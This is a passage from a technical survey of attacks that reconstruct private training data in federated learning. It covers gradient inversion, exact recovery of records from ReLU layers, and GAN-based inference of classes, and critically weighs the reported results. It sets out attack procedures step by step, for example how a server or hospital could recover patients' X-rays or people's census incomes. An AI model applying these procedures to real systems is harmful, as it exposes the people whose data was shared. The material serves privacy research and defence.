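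The attacker needs a second derivative, the derivative of a gradient, to know which way to change the image. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, so Zhu and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function in their image classifier, a convolutional network called ResNet-56. They also removed the network's strides, which make filters skip pixels, and gave it random weights. They tested the attack on handwritten digits, house numbers, small photos of objects, and faces. For single images, the reconstructions were almost identical to the originals, with a few stray pixels.

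The mean squared error was below 0.03 on all four datasets, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier attack that used a GAN. An error of 0.03 corresponds to a PSNR of only about 15 dB, so this limit alone is weak evidence that the attack recovers the images. When Geiping and colleagues reran the method on 100 small photos, using a small untrained network like the one it was designed for, it averaged 46 dB, or a typical error of about half a percent per pixel. The attack therefore recovers images on such a network.

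Batches were harder to recover than single images. The gradient is the same whatever order the images are in, and eight images have 40,320 possible orders. Zhu and colleagues suspected that several of these orders were pulling the search towards them at once. The search converged much faster when they changed one image at a time, though larger batches still took more steps.

Zhu and colleagues also recovered text from the gradients of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. An attacker cannot change a word slightly, so the researchers searched over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and at the end replaced each one with the closest embedding in the model's vocabulary. They tried this on three sentences from a conference website. After 30 steps, one of the sentences, an invitation to submit papers, was complete except for its capital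 letters.

### Labels, directions and smoothness

The original search often ended with the wrong label. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that the attacker doesn't have to search for the label of a single record at all. The last layer of a classifier gives each class $k$ a score $u_k$, and the model converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative for each score is

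$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose the model gives a tuberculosis X-ray probabilities of 0.5 for clear, 0.3 for pneumonia and 0.2 for tuberculosis. The derivatives are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8. Only the correct class has a negative one, and the attacker can see the signs in the last layer's gradient.

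The derivatives of different records in a batch add up, so similar methods usually only estimate how many records belong to each class. Records that share a label are also harder to reconstruct. According to *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), the more images in a batch have the same label, the more closely each image's gradient resembles the gradient of the whole batch. An image of the right class can therefore come fairly close to matching $g$ even if its details are wrong.

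Geiping and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the label and changed what the search minimises:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x \in [0,1]^m}\; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w \ell(f_w(x), y),\, g\rangle}{\lVert \nabla_w \ell(f_w(x), y)\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the search compares their directions and ignores their lengths. Geiping and colleagues argue that the length mostly reflects how well the model already handles the image, while the direction carries information about what is in it. The last term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It penalises speckled images, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

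On the small untrained network, the new method did much worse than the old one, with an average PSNR of 18 dB against 46 dB. But on an untrained ResNet with its usual ReLU functions, the new method reached 20 dB and the old one 10 dB. After the ResNet was trained, these figures fell to 14 dB and 7 dB. PSNR is a poor measure here, because Geiping and colleagues found that the images from the trained ResNet looked better than those from the untrained one, despite their lower score.

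They also attacked a trained 152-layer network with full-size photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The results varied widely between photos. Two pictures of tench, a kind of fish, came out clearly, while one of a black swan revealed almost nothing. Even when the gradient was averaged over 100 smaller images, several of the reconstructions were recognisable.

Two kinds of error in the reconstructed full-size photos affect what they can prove. Objects often appeared in the wrong place or twice, which Geiping and colleagues attribute to training on shifted and flipped copies of pictures. The images also drifted towards features typical of their class. A capercaillie, a large grouse, had bluer feathers than in the original photo, and an owl had larger eyes. The search used no generative model that could have added these features, so they must have come from the classifier.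 Part of what looks like a recovered record can therefore be class inference.

### Separating the records in a batch

The cocktail party attack, which Kariyappa and colleagues published in 2023, exploits the flat space that contains the records of a batch, whereas gradient matching makes no special use of it. The attack is named after the problem of separating the voices in a room with several microphones. The gradient for each neuron in a fully connected layer is a different mixture of the batch's records, and the attack looks for a way to separate these mixtures into statistically independent records.

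Bouros and Liavas combined the two approaches by adding a penalty to Geiping and colleagues' search for candidates that stray from the flat space, which they estimated separately for each fully connected layer. They tested the attack on a trained network with three fully connected layers, without giving the attacker the labels. They scored the results with LPIPS, which compares two images by the features that a neural network extracts from them, and lower scores mean a closer match.

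For 128 photos from Tiny-ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues' method scored 0.406, the cocktail party attack 0.274 and the best combined version 0.092. These figures are for a network with LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that never switches a neuron off completely. With ordinary ReLU, at most ten neurons in the second layer were active, too few to locate the flat space, and the combined versions did worse than the cocktail party attack for batches of 32 or more. For 256 photos from another dataset, CIFAR-10, all the methods scored close to 0.6, and the combined versions no longer had an advantage.

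The attacker doesn't need to know the batch size exactly. When Bouros and Liavas searched for 32 images in a batch of 16, one version's score improved from 0.161 to 0.034, mainly because duplicates could fill the extra 16 places. But they scored only the best 16 images, which assumes that an attacker can recognise and discard the bad ones. That is reasonable for photos but not for rows of numbers.

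They also tried VGG-16, a convolutional network that ends in fully connected layers, and measured how well each method recovered the features at the first fully connected layer. The cocktail party attack was stable, with a cosine similarity to the true features of 0.95 for batches of 16 and 0.92 for batches of 256. The combined methods depended much more on the labels. For batches of 256, the best combined method reached 0.957 with the labels but only 0.614 without them.

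### What generative models add and invent

Features this accurate don't guarantee a good image. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *GUIDE*, ran the cocktail party attack on the same type of network with batches of 4 to 256 ImageNet photos, then searched for images that would produce the recovered features. The resulting images had a PSNR of only 12 to 13 dB at every batch size. Much of the loss in this setting seems to come from converting the features back to pixels.

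A generative model can fill in what is missing at this stage. Rather than search a generator's inputs, Carletti and colleagues trained a diffusion model to repair the attack's typical damage:

1. The attacker collects photos similar to the participant's, calculates the gradients they would produce in the shared model, and runs the ordinary attack on those gradients.
2. This gives pairs of images, each with a damaged version and its original. Carletti and colleagues collected 106,008 pairs.
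3. The attacker trains the diffusion model to turn the damaged version into the original. The final version blended its output with that of a simpler convolutional network.
4. The attacker runs the ordinary attack on the participant's real gradient, and passes the results through the repair models.

For batches of 256, this raised the average PSNR from 12.35 to 14.78 dB and barely changed SSIM, from 0.35 to 0.36. Two scores based on neural networks, where lower is better, moved in opposite directions. LPIPS worsened from 0.48 to 0.54, while DreamSim, a newer score designed to match human judgements of similarity, improved from 0.60 to 0.44. Carletti and colleagues trust DreamSim because the repaired photos look much closer to the originals. Repairing images partway through the search also reduced the number of steps needed. After 4,000 steps, the repaired images had a better DreamSim score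 than the unrepaired images had after 25,000.

But DreamSim gives weight to pose, perspective and object shape. A photo of the right kind of bird in the right pose could score well even if it had a different bird's markings. Carletti and colleagues acknowledge that there is no theoretical guarantee that the attack finds the participant's own images. The version they tested repairs the image once, after the search ends, and doesn't adjust the result to match the gradient again. In an X-ray, the repair might turn a vague smudge into a sharp lesion that the patient never had.

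The attacker also needs suitable training data. Carletti and colleagues took both the participant's and the attacker's photos from ImageNet, without overlap, so the two sets matched about as closely as one could hope. Bouros and Liavas consider the need for suitable data a serious practical limit, and point out that newer methods relax it without removing it.

### Exact recovery from silent neurons

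Methods that recover exact records don't need a generative model to fill in missing details. They rely on ReLU neurons outputting zero for some inputs, and work best when the network starts with a fully connected layer.

The attack in *SPEAR++* (2025) is passive and recovers a whole batch at once. Write the layer's weight gradient as a table $G$ with one row per neuron. It is the product of two smaller tables,

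$$G = E\,X^{\top},$$

where $X$ contains the $B$ records, one per column, and $E$ contains the error signal of every neuron for every record. The attacker knows $G$ but neither factor. Standard linear algebra gives a pair of tables $L$ and $R$ with the same product, but there are infinitely many such pairs. The right one is $E = LQ$ and $X^{\top} = Q^{-1}R$ for some unknown $B \times B$ table $Q$.

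The zeros in $E$ identify $Q$. In a typical network, each neuron is inactive for about half the records, so about half of each column of $E$ is zero. A wrong $Q$ mixes the columns. Unless nonzero entries happen to cancel, a mix of two columns is zero only where both columns are, which would be about a quarter of the entries if their zeros were independent. The attacker therefore looks for the combinations of $L$'s columns with the most zeros.

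SPEAR, an earlier method by Dimitrov and colleagues, searched for the columns of $Q$ by random sampling. Its running time grew exponentially with the batch size, and the method became impractical at around 25 images. *SPEAR++* replaces the sampling with techniques from dictionary learning, the problem of explaining data as combinations of a few unknown parts. It minimises the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $Lq$, where $q$ is a candidate column of $Q$, because this sum tends to be small when many entries are zero.

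The experiments used small CIFAR-10 photos and a network with three fully connected hidden layers. A batch counted as recovered if its average PSNR exceeded 90 dB, a level at which the reconstructions look identical to the originals. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the attack recovered every batch of 65 photos, 41% of batches of 100, and no batches of 150. With 4,000 neurons per layer, it recovered every batch of 150. A wider layer helps the attacker because each additional neuron provides another mixture of the same records.

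The attacker can also check the recovered batch by running it through the layer. If the batch is right, $z_j$ should be positive wherever $E$ has a nonzero entry and zero or negative everywhere else. The search stops early only if every entry matches this pattern.

The method requires that the number of records in a batch not exceed the number of values in each record. This is easy to satisfy for photos, which have thousands of values each, but not for tabular records. One dataset of house sales has 18 input columns, so a batch of 20 houses would be too large.

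Text is easier to recover in one respect, because the attacker has a limited number of words to try. A layer's inputs must lie in the space that its gradient spans, so the attacker can test possible words and discard those that don't fit. DAGER (Petrov et al., 2024) uses the gradients of a language model's attention layers to filter out wrong word sequences and recover the exact text. According to Bouros and Liavas, a newer method, TIGER, combines this information from several layers, which improves the results and makes the attack less sensitive to noise.

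### How an attacker can know that a record is real

An attacker who gets an answer by division has to find out whether it is a record or a mixture. With images this is often obvious, because a mixture may contain impossible pixel values or look like a double exposure. But a mixture of patient records can look like a real patient. For example, an equal mixture of a 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 150 and a 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 is a 50-year-old with a blood pressure of 135. Two methods from 2026 can tell records from mixtures without access to the originals.

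The first is a passive attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*. It starts with the neurons that respond to only one record and uses what they reveal to unlock the others:

1. Divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient at every neuron, and merge identical answers.
2. Test which of the answers are real records, and find their labels.
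3. Calculate what these records contributed to the gradient, and subtract it.
4. Repeat until no new answer passes the test.

In the earlier example, one neuron had a weight gradient of (1, −1.5, 1.25) and a bias gradient of 0.25, and dividing the first by the second gave a mixture of records. Suppose a second neuron is inactive for (0, 4, 1), so the same division there gives the other record, (2, −1, 3). The attacker runs (2, −1, 3) through the model and finds that its error signal at the first neuron was 0.5. Subtracting this record's contribution from the first neuron's gradients leaves a weight gradient of (0, −1, −0.25) and a bias gradient of −0.25, and dividing these gives (0, 4, 1).

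The test in step 2 also runs the answer through the attacker's copy of the model. If a neuron responds to only one record in the batch, its bias gradient must equal

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\big)\,\frac{\partial u_k}{\partial z_j}$$

The attacker knows everything on the right-hand side except the label $y$, so it tries every possible label. Suppose that a batch has 20 X-rays and the model assigns a candidate X-ray probabilities of 0.5 for clear, 0.3 for pneumonia and 0.2 for tuberculosis. Suppose also that raising $z_j$ changes the three class scores at rates of 1, −2 and 3, respectively. The bias gradient should then be −0.025 if the X-ray is clear, 0.125 if it shows pneumonia and −0.125 if it shows tuberculosis. If the observed value is −0.125, the attacker accepts the candidate and labels it tuberculosis. If no label fits, the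 candidate is a mixture of X-rays.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi prove that for randomly drawn weights, two labels have zero probability of giving the same value at every neuron that isolates the record. They argue less formally against mixtures, on the grounds that no single record and label will reproduce an observed gradient that comes from several records. In their experiments every recovered record had the correct label.

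The experiments used a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, random initial weights and a single FedSGD gradient. The table gives the average share of records that the passive attack recovered at three batch sizes. HARUS contains motion data from smartphones, with 561 numbers per record, and the other datasets contain images.

| Data | 64 records | 128 records | 256 records |
|---|---|---|---|
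| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwriting) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi emphasise that 94–100% of records can be recovered from batches of up to 128. This is right for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but not for image data in general. The ImageNet result is also less alarming than it sounds, because the photos went straight into a fully connected layer, and few real image classifiers begin with one. The percentages are not directly comparable with those for *SPEAR++*, which count whole batches rather than individual records.

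The sharp drop between batch sizes of 128 and 256 comes from how the cascade starts. Each neuron responds to the records on one side of a flat boundary, so only a record at the outer edge of the batch can be alone on its side. Once the attacker subtracts the outer records, others become the new edge. The process stops if too few neurons isolate a record. In one batch of 256, the attack recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records in successive passes, then stalled with 61 recovered in total.

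The records at the edge are the unusual ones. The first ImageNet photos recovered were darker than typical images. In a hospital, the patients most at risk might be those with the most unusual X-rays.

The second method, from *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), can handle much larger batches but requires an active server that alters the model it sends out. The server gives all the neurons in the first layer the same weights but different biases. Each neuron calculates the same weighted sum of a record's columns but activates only if the sum is above its own threshold. After some rescaling, subtracting one neuron's gradient from its neighbour's leaves only the contributions of the records whose sums lie between the two thresholds. Diana and colleagues call this interval a slice. If a slice contains only one record, division recovers it.

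To find out whether the slice contains only one record, the server sends new weights for the last layer in the next round and divides the slice with at least one more threshold. The new weights change each record's error signal by a different factor. Suppose the slice contains only (2, −1, 3), with error signals of 0.5 in the first round and 0.3 in the second. The server gets (1, −0.5, 1.5) and then (0.6, −0.3, 0.9), which is the first list multiplied by 0.6. Now suppose the slice also contains (0, 4, 1), with error signals of −0.25 and 0.6, and the new threshold fails to separate the two records. The server gets (1, −1.5, 1.25) and then (0.6, 2.1, 1.5), which are not multiples of each other.

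In general, the server checks whether the old slice's list of numbers is a combination of the lists from its new parts. Diana and colleagues prove that if it is, then with probability 1 every non-empty part contains exactly one record. The proof assumes that the records in the slice are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. In their main tests, each participant calculated every gradient from its whole dataset, so the same records were present in every round.

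In a test on a network with three fully connected layers and 2,048 census records of people in California, the attack recovered every record in 11 rounds, including each person's income, which the model was learning to predict. It certified the records in round 12. An earlier attack by the same group took 20 rounds, even with a favourable setting that a real attacker couldn't have known. After four rounds, that attack had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records but also about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart. The new attack produced no false records on the census data. It also recovered complete sets of house sales and CIFAR-10 photos, but rounding errors prevented it from recovering every HARUS record.

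## Synthesising records of a class the attacker does not hold

An attacker who has no gradient from the victim can still synthesise records using the model itself. A classifier trained to recognise tuberculosis gives every image a tuberculosis score, and the attacker can keep changing an image until its score is high. Many high-scoring images look nothing like an X-ray, so most of the effort in class inference goes into restricting the search to realistic images.

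### Searching for the highest score

In the simplest version of this search, which Fredrikson and colleagues used to produce their faces, the attacker adjusts the input directly.

Suppose that records have only two features. Class A contains (1, 3) and (3, 1), and class B contains their negatives, (−1, −3) and (−3, −1). Swapping the two features leaves the training data unchanged, so a linear classifier that starts with equal weights will keep them equal. If both weights are 0.5, the probability of class A is

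$$p(A \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2)}}$$

The model gives both real records in class A an 88% probability of belonging to that class. Raising either feature increases the score at the same rate, so a search that starts at (0, 0) moves along the diagonal, and the score keeps rising however far it goes. If the attacker allows only inputs of the same length as the real records, √10, the highest-scoring input is (√5, √5), or about (2.24, 2.24). Its probability is 90%, higher than for either real record, although it is not a real record itself.

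The search recovers one property the two records share, that both features are positive. It does not recover that one feature is always three times the other, because the classifier can separate the classes without using this ratio. For the same reason, the search can return inputs that look much less like the real records. The classifier gives the point (10, −6) 88%, the same as the real records, and a search that starts at (9, −7) reaches it by adding 1 to each feature. Wen and colleagues note that the method settles on a high-confidence input near its starting point, so the quality of the result depends heavily on where it starts.

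An image has thousands of features, which leaves far more room for such inputs. Hitaj and colleagues trained a convolutional network on all 60,000 MNIST training images and ran the search for each digit. It failed to produce clear digits, although the method had worked well on fully connected networks.

One remedy is to penalise unnatural inputs. DeepDream, which began as a tool for interpreting networks, penalises speckled images and large pixel values. DeepInversion also favours images that match the mean and variance of each feature over the training data, which the network's batch normalisation layers store. In the example, each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 5 over the four records. But (2.24, 2.24) and its negative together have the same mean and variance, so this penalty wouldn't rule them out.

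### Training a GAN against the shared model

A generator can restrict the search to realistic images, but it needs training. A GAN trains its generator against a discriminator, which normally learns from real images, and the attacker has none from the target class. Hitaj and colleagues realised that in collaborative training, the victim trains the shared model on its own data, so the attacker can use that model as the discriminator.

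The attack takes place in a training scheme by Shokri and Shmatikov in which participants take turns. Each one downloads some or all of the model's parameters from a server, trains on its own data, and uploads some or all of the changes to the parameters. The server is honest, and the participants agree beforehand on the network architecture and the list of classes.

Suppose hospital A wants to know what hospital C's tuberculosis X-rays look like. When the hospitals agree on the classes, A adds a fourth, sarcoidosis (another lung disease), although it has no such X-rays. The attack then goes as follows:

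1. The hospitals train normally until the model's accuracy passes a threshold.
2. Hospital C downloads the model, trains on its own X-rays, including those that show tuberculosis, and uploads its changes.
3. Hospital A downloads the updated model and makes a private copy to use as a discriminator.
4. A trains a generator, $G$, against this copy, so that the copy assigns its images to tuberculosis.
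5. A labels a batch of the generator's images "sarcoidosis", adds them to its own X-rays, trains on the mixture and uploads its changes.
6. C takes its next turn, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

Step 4 is still class-score maximisation. But A now adjusts the generator's parameters instead of individual pixels:

$$\min_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log p_w(\text{tuberculosis} \mid G(z))\big]$$

Hitaj and colleagues compare the generator to a police sketch artist, who has never seen the suspect and works from a witness's feedback.

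Step 5 makes the attack active. Suppose the model gave one of C's tuberculosis X-rays a 95% probability of tuberculosis before A trained it to classify similar images as sarcoidosis, and now gives it 50%. The derivative of the loss with respect to the tuberculosis score is the probability minus 1, so it has gone from −0.05 to −0.5. The X-ray now has ten times as much influence on that score in C's next update. To reduce its loss, C's model has to learn what distinguishes real tuberculosis X-rays from A's synthetic ones, and A's generator can learn the same differences from the next download.

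In the first experiments, the victim held the MNIST digits 0 to 4, and the attacker held 5 to 9 and used an eleventh output for the invented class. Hitaj and colleagues tried three levels of sharing: full uploads and downloads, full downloads with 10% uploads, and 10% in both directions. The generator produced recognisable digits at all three.

They also used the 400 photos of 40 people from the 2015 face attack. With two participants holding 20 people each, the attacker got reasonably good likenesses, though some were noisy. Hitaj and colleagues blame the small dataset, because the model's accuracy suffered when participants uploaded few of their changes. In a larger test with 41 participants, each of the 40 honest ones held photos of one person, and the attacker had no data at all except what its generator produced. Everyone shared all their parameters, and the attacker still obtained a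 recognisable picture of the victim. (Hitaj and colleagues also ran versions with differential privacy.)

Without the invented label, the attack is passive. Hitaj and colleagues compared the active and passive versions on 0s and 3s, with no digits in common between the participants. The invented label made the images much sharper after only 50 passes per participant. The generator generally began producing good images once the model's accuracy reached about 80%, so the attacker didn't need to wait until training ended.

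These experiments show that a participant can learn what an unfamiliar class looks like when its members look alike, a condition that Melis and colleagues consider essential to the results. Hitaj and colleagues placed each synthetic digit next to the most similar image in the victim's training data, but this doesn't establish that the attack recovers records, because a typical 3 will resemble something in any large collection of 3s. They also gave no success rate, so it is hard to know how representative the pictures are.

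### What happens when the server averages

In Hitaj and colleagues' scheme, the attacker's changes went directly into the shared model. Federated averaging first averages them with the other participants' changes. With 20 equally weighted participants, an attacker who changes a parameter by 0.1 shifts it in the shared model by only 0.005, so the invented label loses much of its effect.

*Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2019) tested the attack in this setting with 20 participants and the same face photos. The generator did not converge. The attack also lowered the shared model's accuracy and made it swing widely from round to round, which might well make the other participants suspicious. By contrast, Hitaj and colleagues had found that the invented label sped up learning when two participants took turns.

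A later test was more favourable to the attacker. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) reran the attack on MNIST under federated averaging, with the digit 3 as the target. With 10 participants, each making two passes over their data per round, clearly recognisable 3s appeared after three rounds. With 100 participants, the images were much worse but still recognisable. On CIFAR-10 photos, the attack never succeeded in 30 rounds, although the experimenters had not tuned its settings for them.

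These results don't necessarily conflict, because handwritten 3s are much simpler than faces. The later experiment also may not have tested the attack strictly. It divided the data in ways that spread every digit across the participants, so the attacker may have had some 3s of its own.

Both papers object that the invented label needs an extra output in the shared model, which an ordinary participant has no authority to add. This objection is strong for phones, where the server sets the model. It is weaker for a few hospitals that negotiate the list of classes among themselves, since none of them could easily check whether another really has sarcoidosis patients.

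### Aiming at one participant

Hitaj and colleagues' attacker learns about a class but not who holds it. If hospitals B and C both had tuberculosis cases, the attacker would train the generator using a model that reflects both hospitals' data. A server can better identify who holds the class because it receives each participant's update separately.

Wang and colleagues designed an attack for the server, called mGAN-AI, which tries to generate images typical of one participant's data. Its discriminator uses the layers of the shared model but has three kinds of output. They indicate whether an image is real, which class it belongs to, and whether it comes from the victim. In each round, the server does the following:

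1. It sends out the shared model $w_t$ and receives every participant's update.
2. It loads $w_t + \Delta_v$ into the discriminator, where $\Delta_v$ is the victim's update. This is the model as it stood after the victim's local training.
3. For each participant, it searches for synthetic images that would have produced that participant's update. It labels the results "victim" or "other".
4. It trains the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones, and the victim's images from everyone else's. The real images come from an auxiliary dataset, such as the test set that the server uses to monitor training.
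5. It trains the generator to produce images that the discriminator considers real, assigns to the requested class and attributes to the victim.

Step 3 is gradient matching with a penalty on speckled images, so the attack includes a data reconstruction attack. But the reconstructions only have to be good enough to train the discriminator to detect what is unusual about the victim.

This version is passive. In the active version, the server isolates the victim by sending it a separate copy of the model that nobody else contributes to. The discriminator then doesn't need to identify participants, and step 3 is unnecessary.

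To test whether the passive attack picks up the victim's characteristics, Wang and colleagues gave each of 10 participants 100 MNIST digits from three random classes, which could overlap. They rotated only the victim's digits, and the generator produced rotated digits. In a similar test with faces, the victim held photos of two people wearing glasses, while other participants had photos of the same two people without glasses. The generated faces of these two people wore glasses, and the generated faces of people who weren't in the victim's data were badly distorted.

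This is stronger evidence than a resemblance to the nearest training image. Other participants had the same digits and the same people, so the rotation and the glasses must have come from the victim's data. But all the victim's images of a class share these properties. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack reconstructs "the actual training samples", but the tests don't show this, because a new picture of the same person in glasses would also have passed.

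They also compared the attacks by inception score. A classifier gives each image $x$ a list of class probabilities $p(y \mid x)$, and the score measures how far these lists differ from their average, $p(y)$:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\Vert\, p(y)\big)\Big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical. The score is 1 if the classifier responds to every image in the same way, and rises if it is confident about each image but assigns different images to different classes. Wang and colleagues calculated it for 400 images from each attack, using the face photos and 20 participants:

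| Images | Inception score |
|---|---|
| Real photos | 1.55 |
| mGAN-AI, active | 1.61 |
| mGAN-AI, passive | 1.42 |
| Hitaj and colleagues' attack | 1.18 |
| Class-score maximisation on pixels | 1.01 |

Wang and colleagues report that this order matches how the images look. But the score is poor evidence about privacy, because it is calculated without comparing the images with the victim's photos. The active attack even scored higher than the real photos.

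The passive attack did not affect the shared model's accuracy, and the active one lowered it slightly. Both require the server to read individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. The passive attack also needs the auxiliary dataset to resemble the participants' data. Wang and colleagues think a server will usually have a suitable test set, but that may not be true where the participants own all the relevant data, as hospitals often do.

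### Inverting the shared model in every round

A participant can also treat each shared model as a finished one and invert it. *FedInverse* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three attacks that other researchers had developed for ordinary models. The attacker doesn't need to invent a label or alter its updates.

All three rely on a generator that the attacker trains beforehand on public images. The idea goes back to Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret Revealer*, who introduced the generative model-inversion attack (GMI) because earlier attempts on neural networks, even simple ones, had not produced convincing images. The attacker searches for the generator's input $z$:

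$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \; -D(G(z)) - \lambda \log p_w(y \mid G(z))$$

The first term penalises images that the GAN's discriminator, $D$, scores as unrealistic. The second favours images that the shared model assigns to the target class $y$, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

In the two-feature example, suppose the features of every public record differ by exactly 2, and the generator has learned this, so it can't produce (2.24, 2.24). The highest-scoring records it can produce with a length of at most √10 are (1, 3) and (3, 1), which are the two real records in class A. The attack would appear to have recovered them, but the classifier revealed only that both features should be large, and the rest of the information came from the public data.

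The second attack, KED-MI, uses the shared model while training the GAN as well. The attacker runs the public images through the model and trains the discriminator to predict the resulting class probabilities as well as to spot synthetic images. The attacker then searches for the mean and spread of a distribution of $z$ for each class, rather than a single $z$, and can generate any number of images from it. The third attack, VMI, also searches for a distribution but uses StyleGAN, a generator that can mix features from several inputs.

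Wu and colleagues ran their main test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. They chose 1,000 people and divided these people's 30,027 photos equally among all the participants except the attacker. The attacker trained its generator on 30,000 photos from the rest of the collection. Five participants took part in each of ten rounds. A separate classifier with about 98% accuracy judged whether each synthetic face belonged to the intended person. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

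| Attack | Round 1 | Round 2 | Best of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 8.5% | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| KED-MI | 39.5% | 53.5% | 57.8% |
| VMI | 16.9% | 27.3% | 36.7% |

The attacks improved as the shared model improved. In the GMI and KED-MI experiments, the model's accuracy rose from 66% to 80% between the first two rounds and then levelled off, and KED-MI's success rate followed a similar pattern. The VMI results are not directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues ran VMI on a different network, which learned more slowly.

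KED-MI's success rate was about five times GMI's, but its images had an FID between about 225 and 250, much worse than GMI's 97 to 109. The classifier identified far more of them, even though as a collection they were less like the real photos. Wu and colleagues accept that the results don't fully match the originals and that people may not see much resemblance, but point out that such a face could still get past a face recognition system. That would be a serious security problem, though a different one from revealing what someone looks like.

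For MNIST, the honest participants held the digits 0 to 4, and the attacker trained its generator on 5 to 9. Ten of 100 participants joined each round. After five rounds, the classifier assigned 56% of GMI's images and 80% of KED-MI's to the intended digit. GMI's result varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. The paper also reports top-five accuracy, which was usually close to 100%, but this means little when there are at most ten digits to choose from.

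Some of the errors came from the generator's training data. When the attacker asked for a 4, the generator tended to produce a 9, the most similar digit in that data. Wu and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a term that makes the generated images more varied. It measures the statistical dependence between the two halves of each batch. This raised KED-MI's best result on faces from 57.8% to 60.1% and GMI's on digits from 56% to 60%. Both gains are smaller than the standard deviations of the results, so they may be partly due to chance.

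KED-MI's success rate on digits was 87% with a generator trained on pictures of clothing, higher than with one trained on other digits. Its FID was worse, however, at 192 compared with 176. This may be because the classifier accepted images that a person wouldn't recognise as digits, in which case the success rates overstate what the attacker learned.

How the participants trained made less difference. When all 100 participants instead of ten took part in every MNIST round, GMI's success rate fell from 56% to 48% and KED-MI's from 80% to 73%. On faces, KED-MI's best result stayed between 58% and 67% when the batch size and the number of local passes changed. This makes sense for an attack that uses the model's parameters and doesn't need to separate the training steps that produced them.

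Hitaj and colleagues' attacker was a participant, and even the passive version of their attack came seven years before *FedInverse*. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe *FedInverse* as the first study to show that an apparently normal participant can obtain others' data by inverting the shared model. The study adds evidence that stronger inversion methods work on a shared model of 1,000 faces, without any interference in training.

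### Research since 2025

There seems to be little new research on class inference in federated learning. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes Cross-Client GANs, an attack by Huang and Xiang in which a malicious participant trains a generator alongside the shared model to produce images that resemble other participants' medical data. This is close to the method of Hitaj and colleagues. Another survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), lists an active GAN-based attack tested only on MNIST and synthetic data.

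Researchers have mostly used diffusion models for data reconstruction. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) discusses diffusion models and GANs as ways to improve gradient inversion, and Carletti and colleagues used a diffusion model to repair images they had recovered from gradients. In principle, a diffusion model could also replace the GAN in an attack like GMI.

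Newer attacks by participants have also moved towards reconstructing particular records. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) combines gradient inversion with manipulated updates so that a participant can reconstruct other participants' data. *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025) targets data that a participant has asked the others to remove from the model. The attacker compares the model before and after the removal to reconstruct deleted images. If a whole class was removed, the attacker infers its label but does not synthesise an image of it.

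In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) had participants generate digits they didn't hold. They used a conditional GAN, which produces images for a requested label, and then gave the images wrong labels to damage the shared model. The method resembles Hitaj and colleagues' use of an invented label, except that the attacker wants to sabotage the model rather than learn about other participants' data.

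PLGMI, a newer inversion attack on ordinary models, is among those Wen and colleagues benchmarked. It runs public images through the target model, selects those that score highest for each class, and trains a conditional GAN on them. The attacker can then search within one class at a time. A participant in federated learning could use PLGMI as Wu and colleagues used the three older attacks, because it needs only the model's parameters and a collection of public images.

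## What the server, a participant and an outsider can each attempt

An attacker's position largely determines which of the two attacks it can attempt. Data reconstruction works best on an update computed from a few records, and only the server receives such updates directly. Class inference requires access to a model that has learned the class, which the server and every participant have.

*Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) sorts gradient inversion attacks by whether the attacker is an honest-but-curious server, a malicious server or a malicious participant. In this report's terms, these are a passive server, an active server and an active participant. For class inference, a passive participant and an outsider who has only the finished model also matter.

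### A passive server

A passive server receives every update separately and knows who sent it, so it can choose a victim and attack that victim's update directly. It has the model architecture and training settings, and can often infer the labels. Having access to images similar to the victim's improves the results, but many methods don't need them.

Participants have nothing to detect in a passive attack, since the server sends them ordinary models and can analyse the saved updates months later. The attack's main difficulty is batch size. Shi and colleagues found that passive attacks generally recover single images accurately but struggle with larger batches and larger images. The newer exact methods can handle batches of about a hundred records on networks that start with a fully connected layer.

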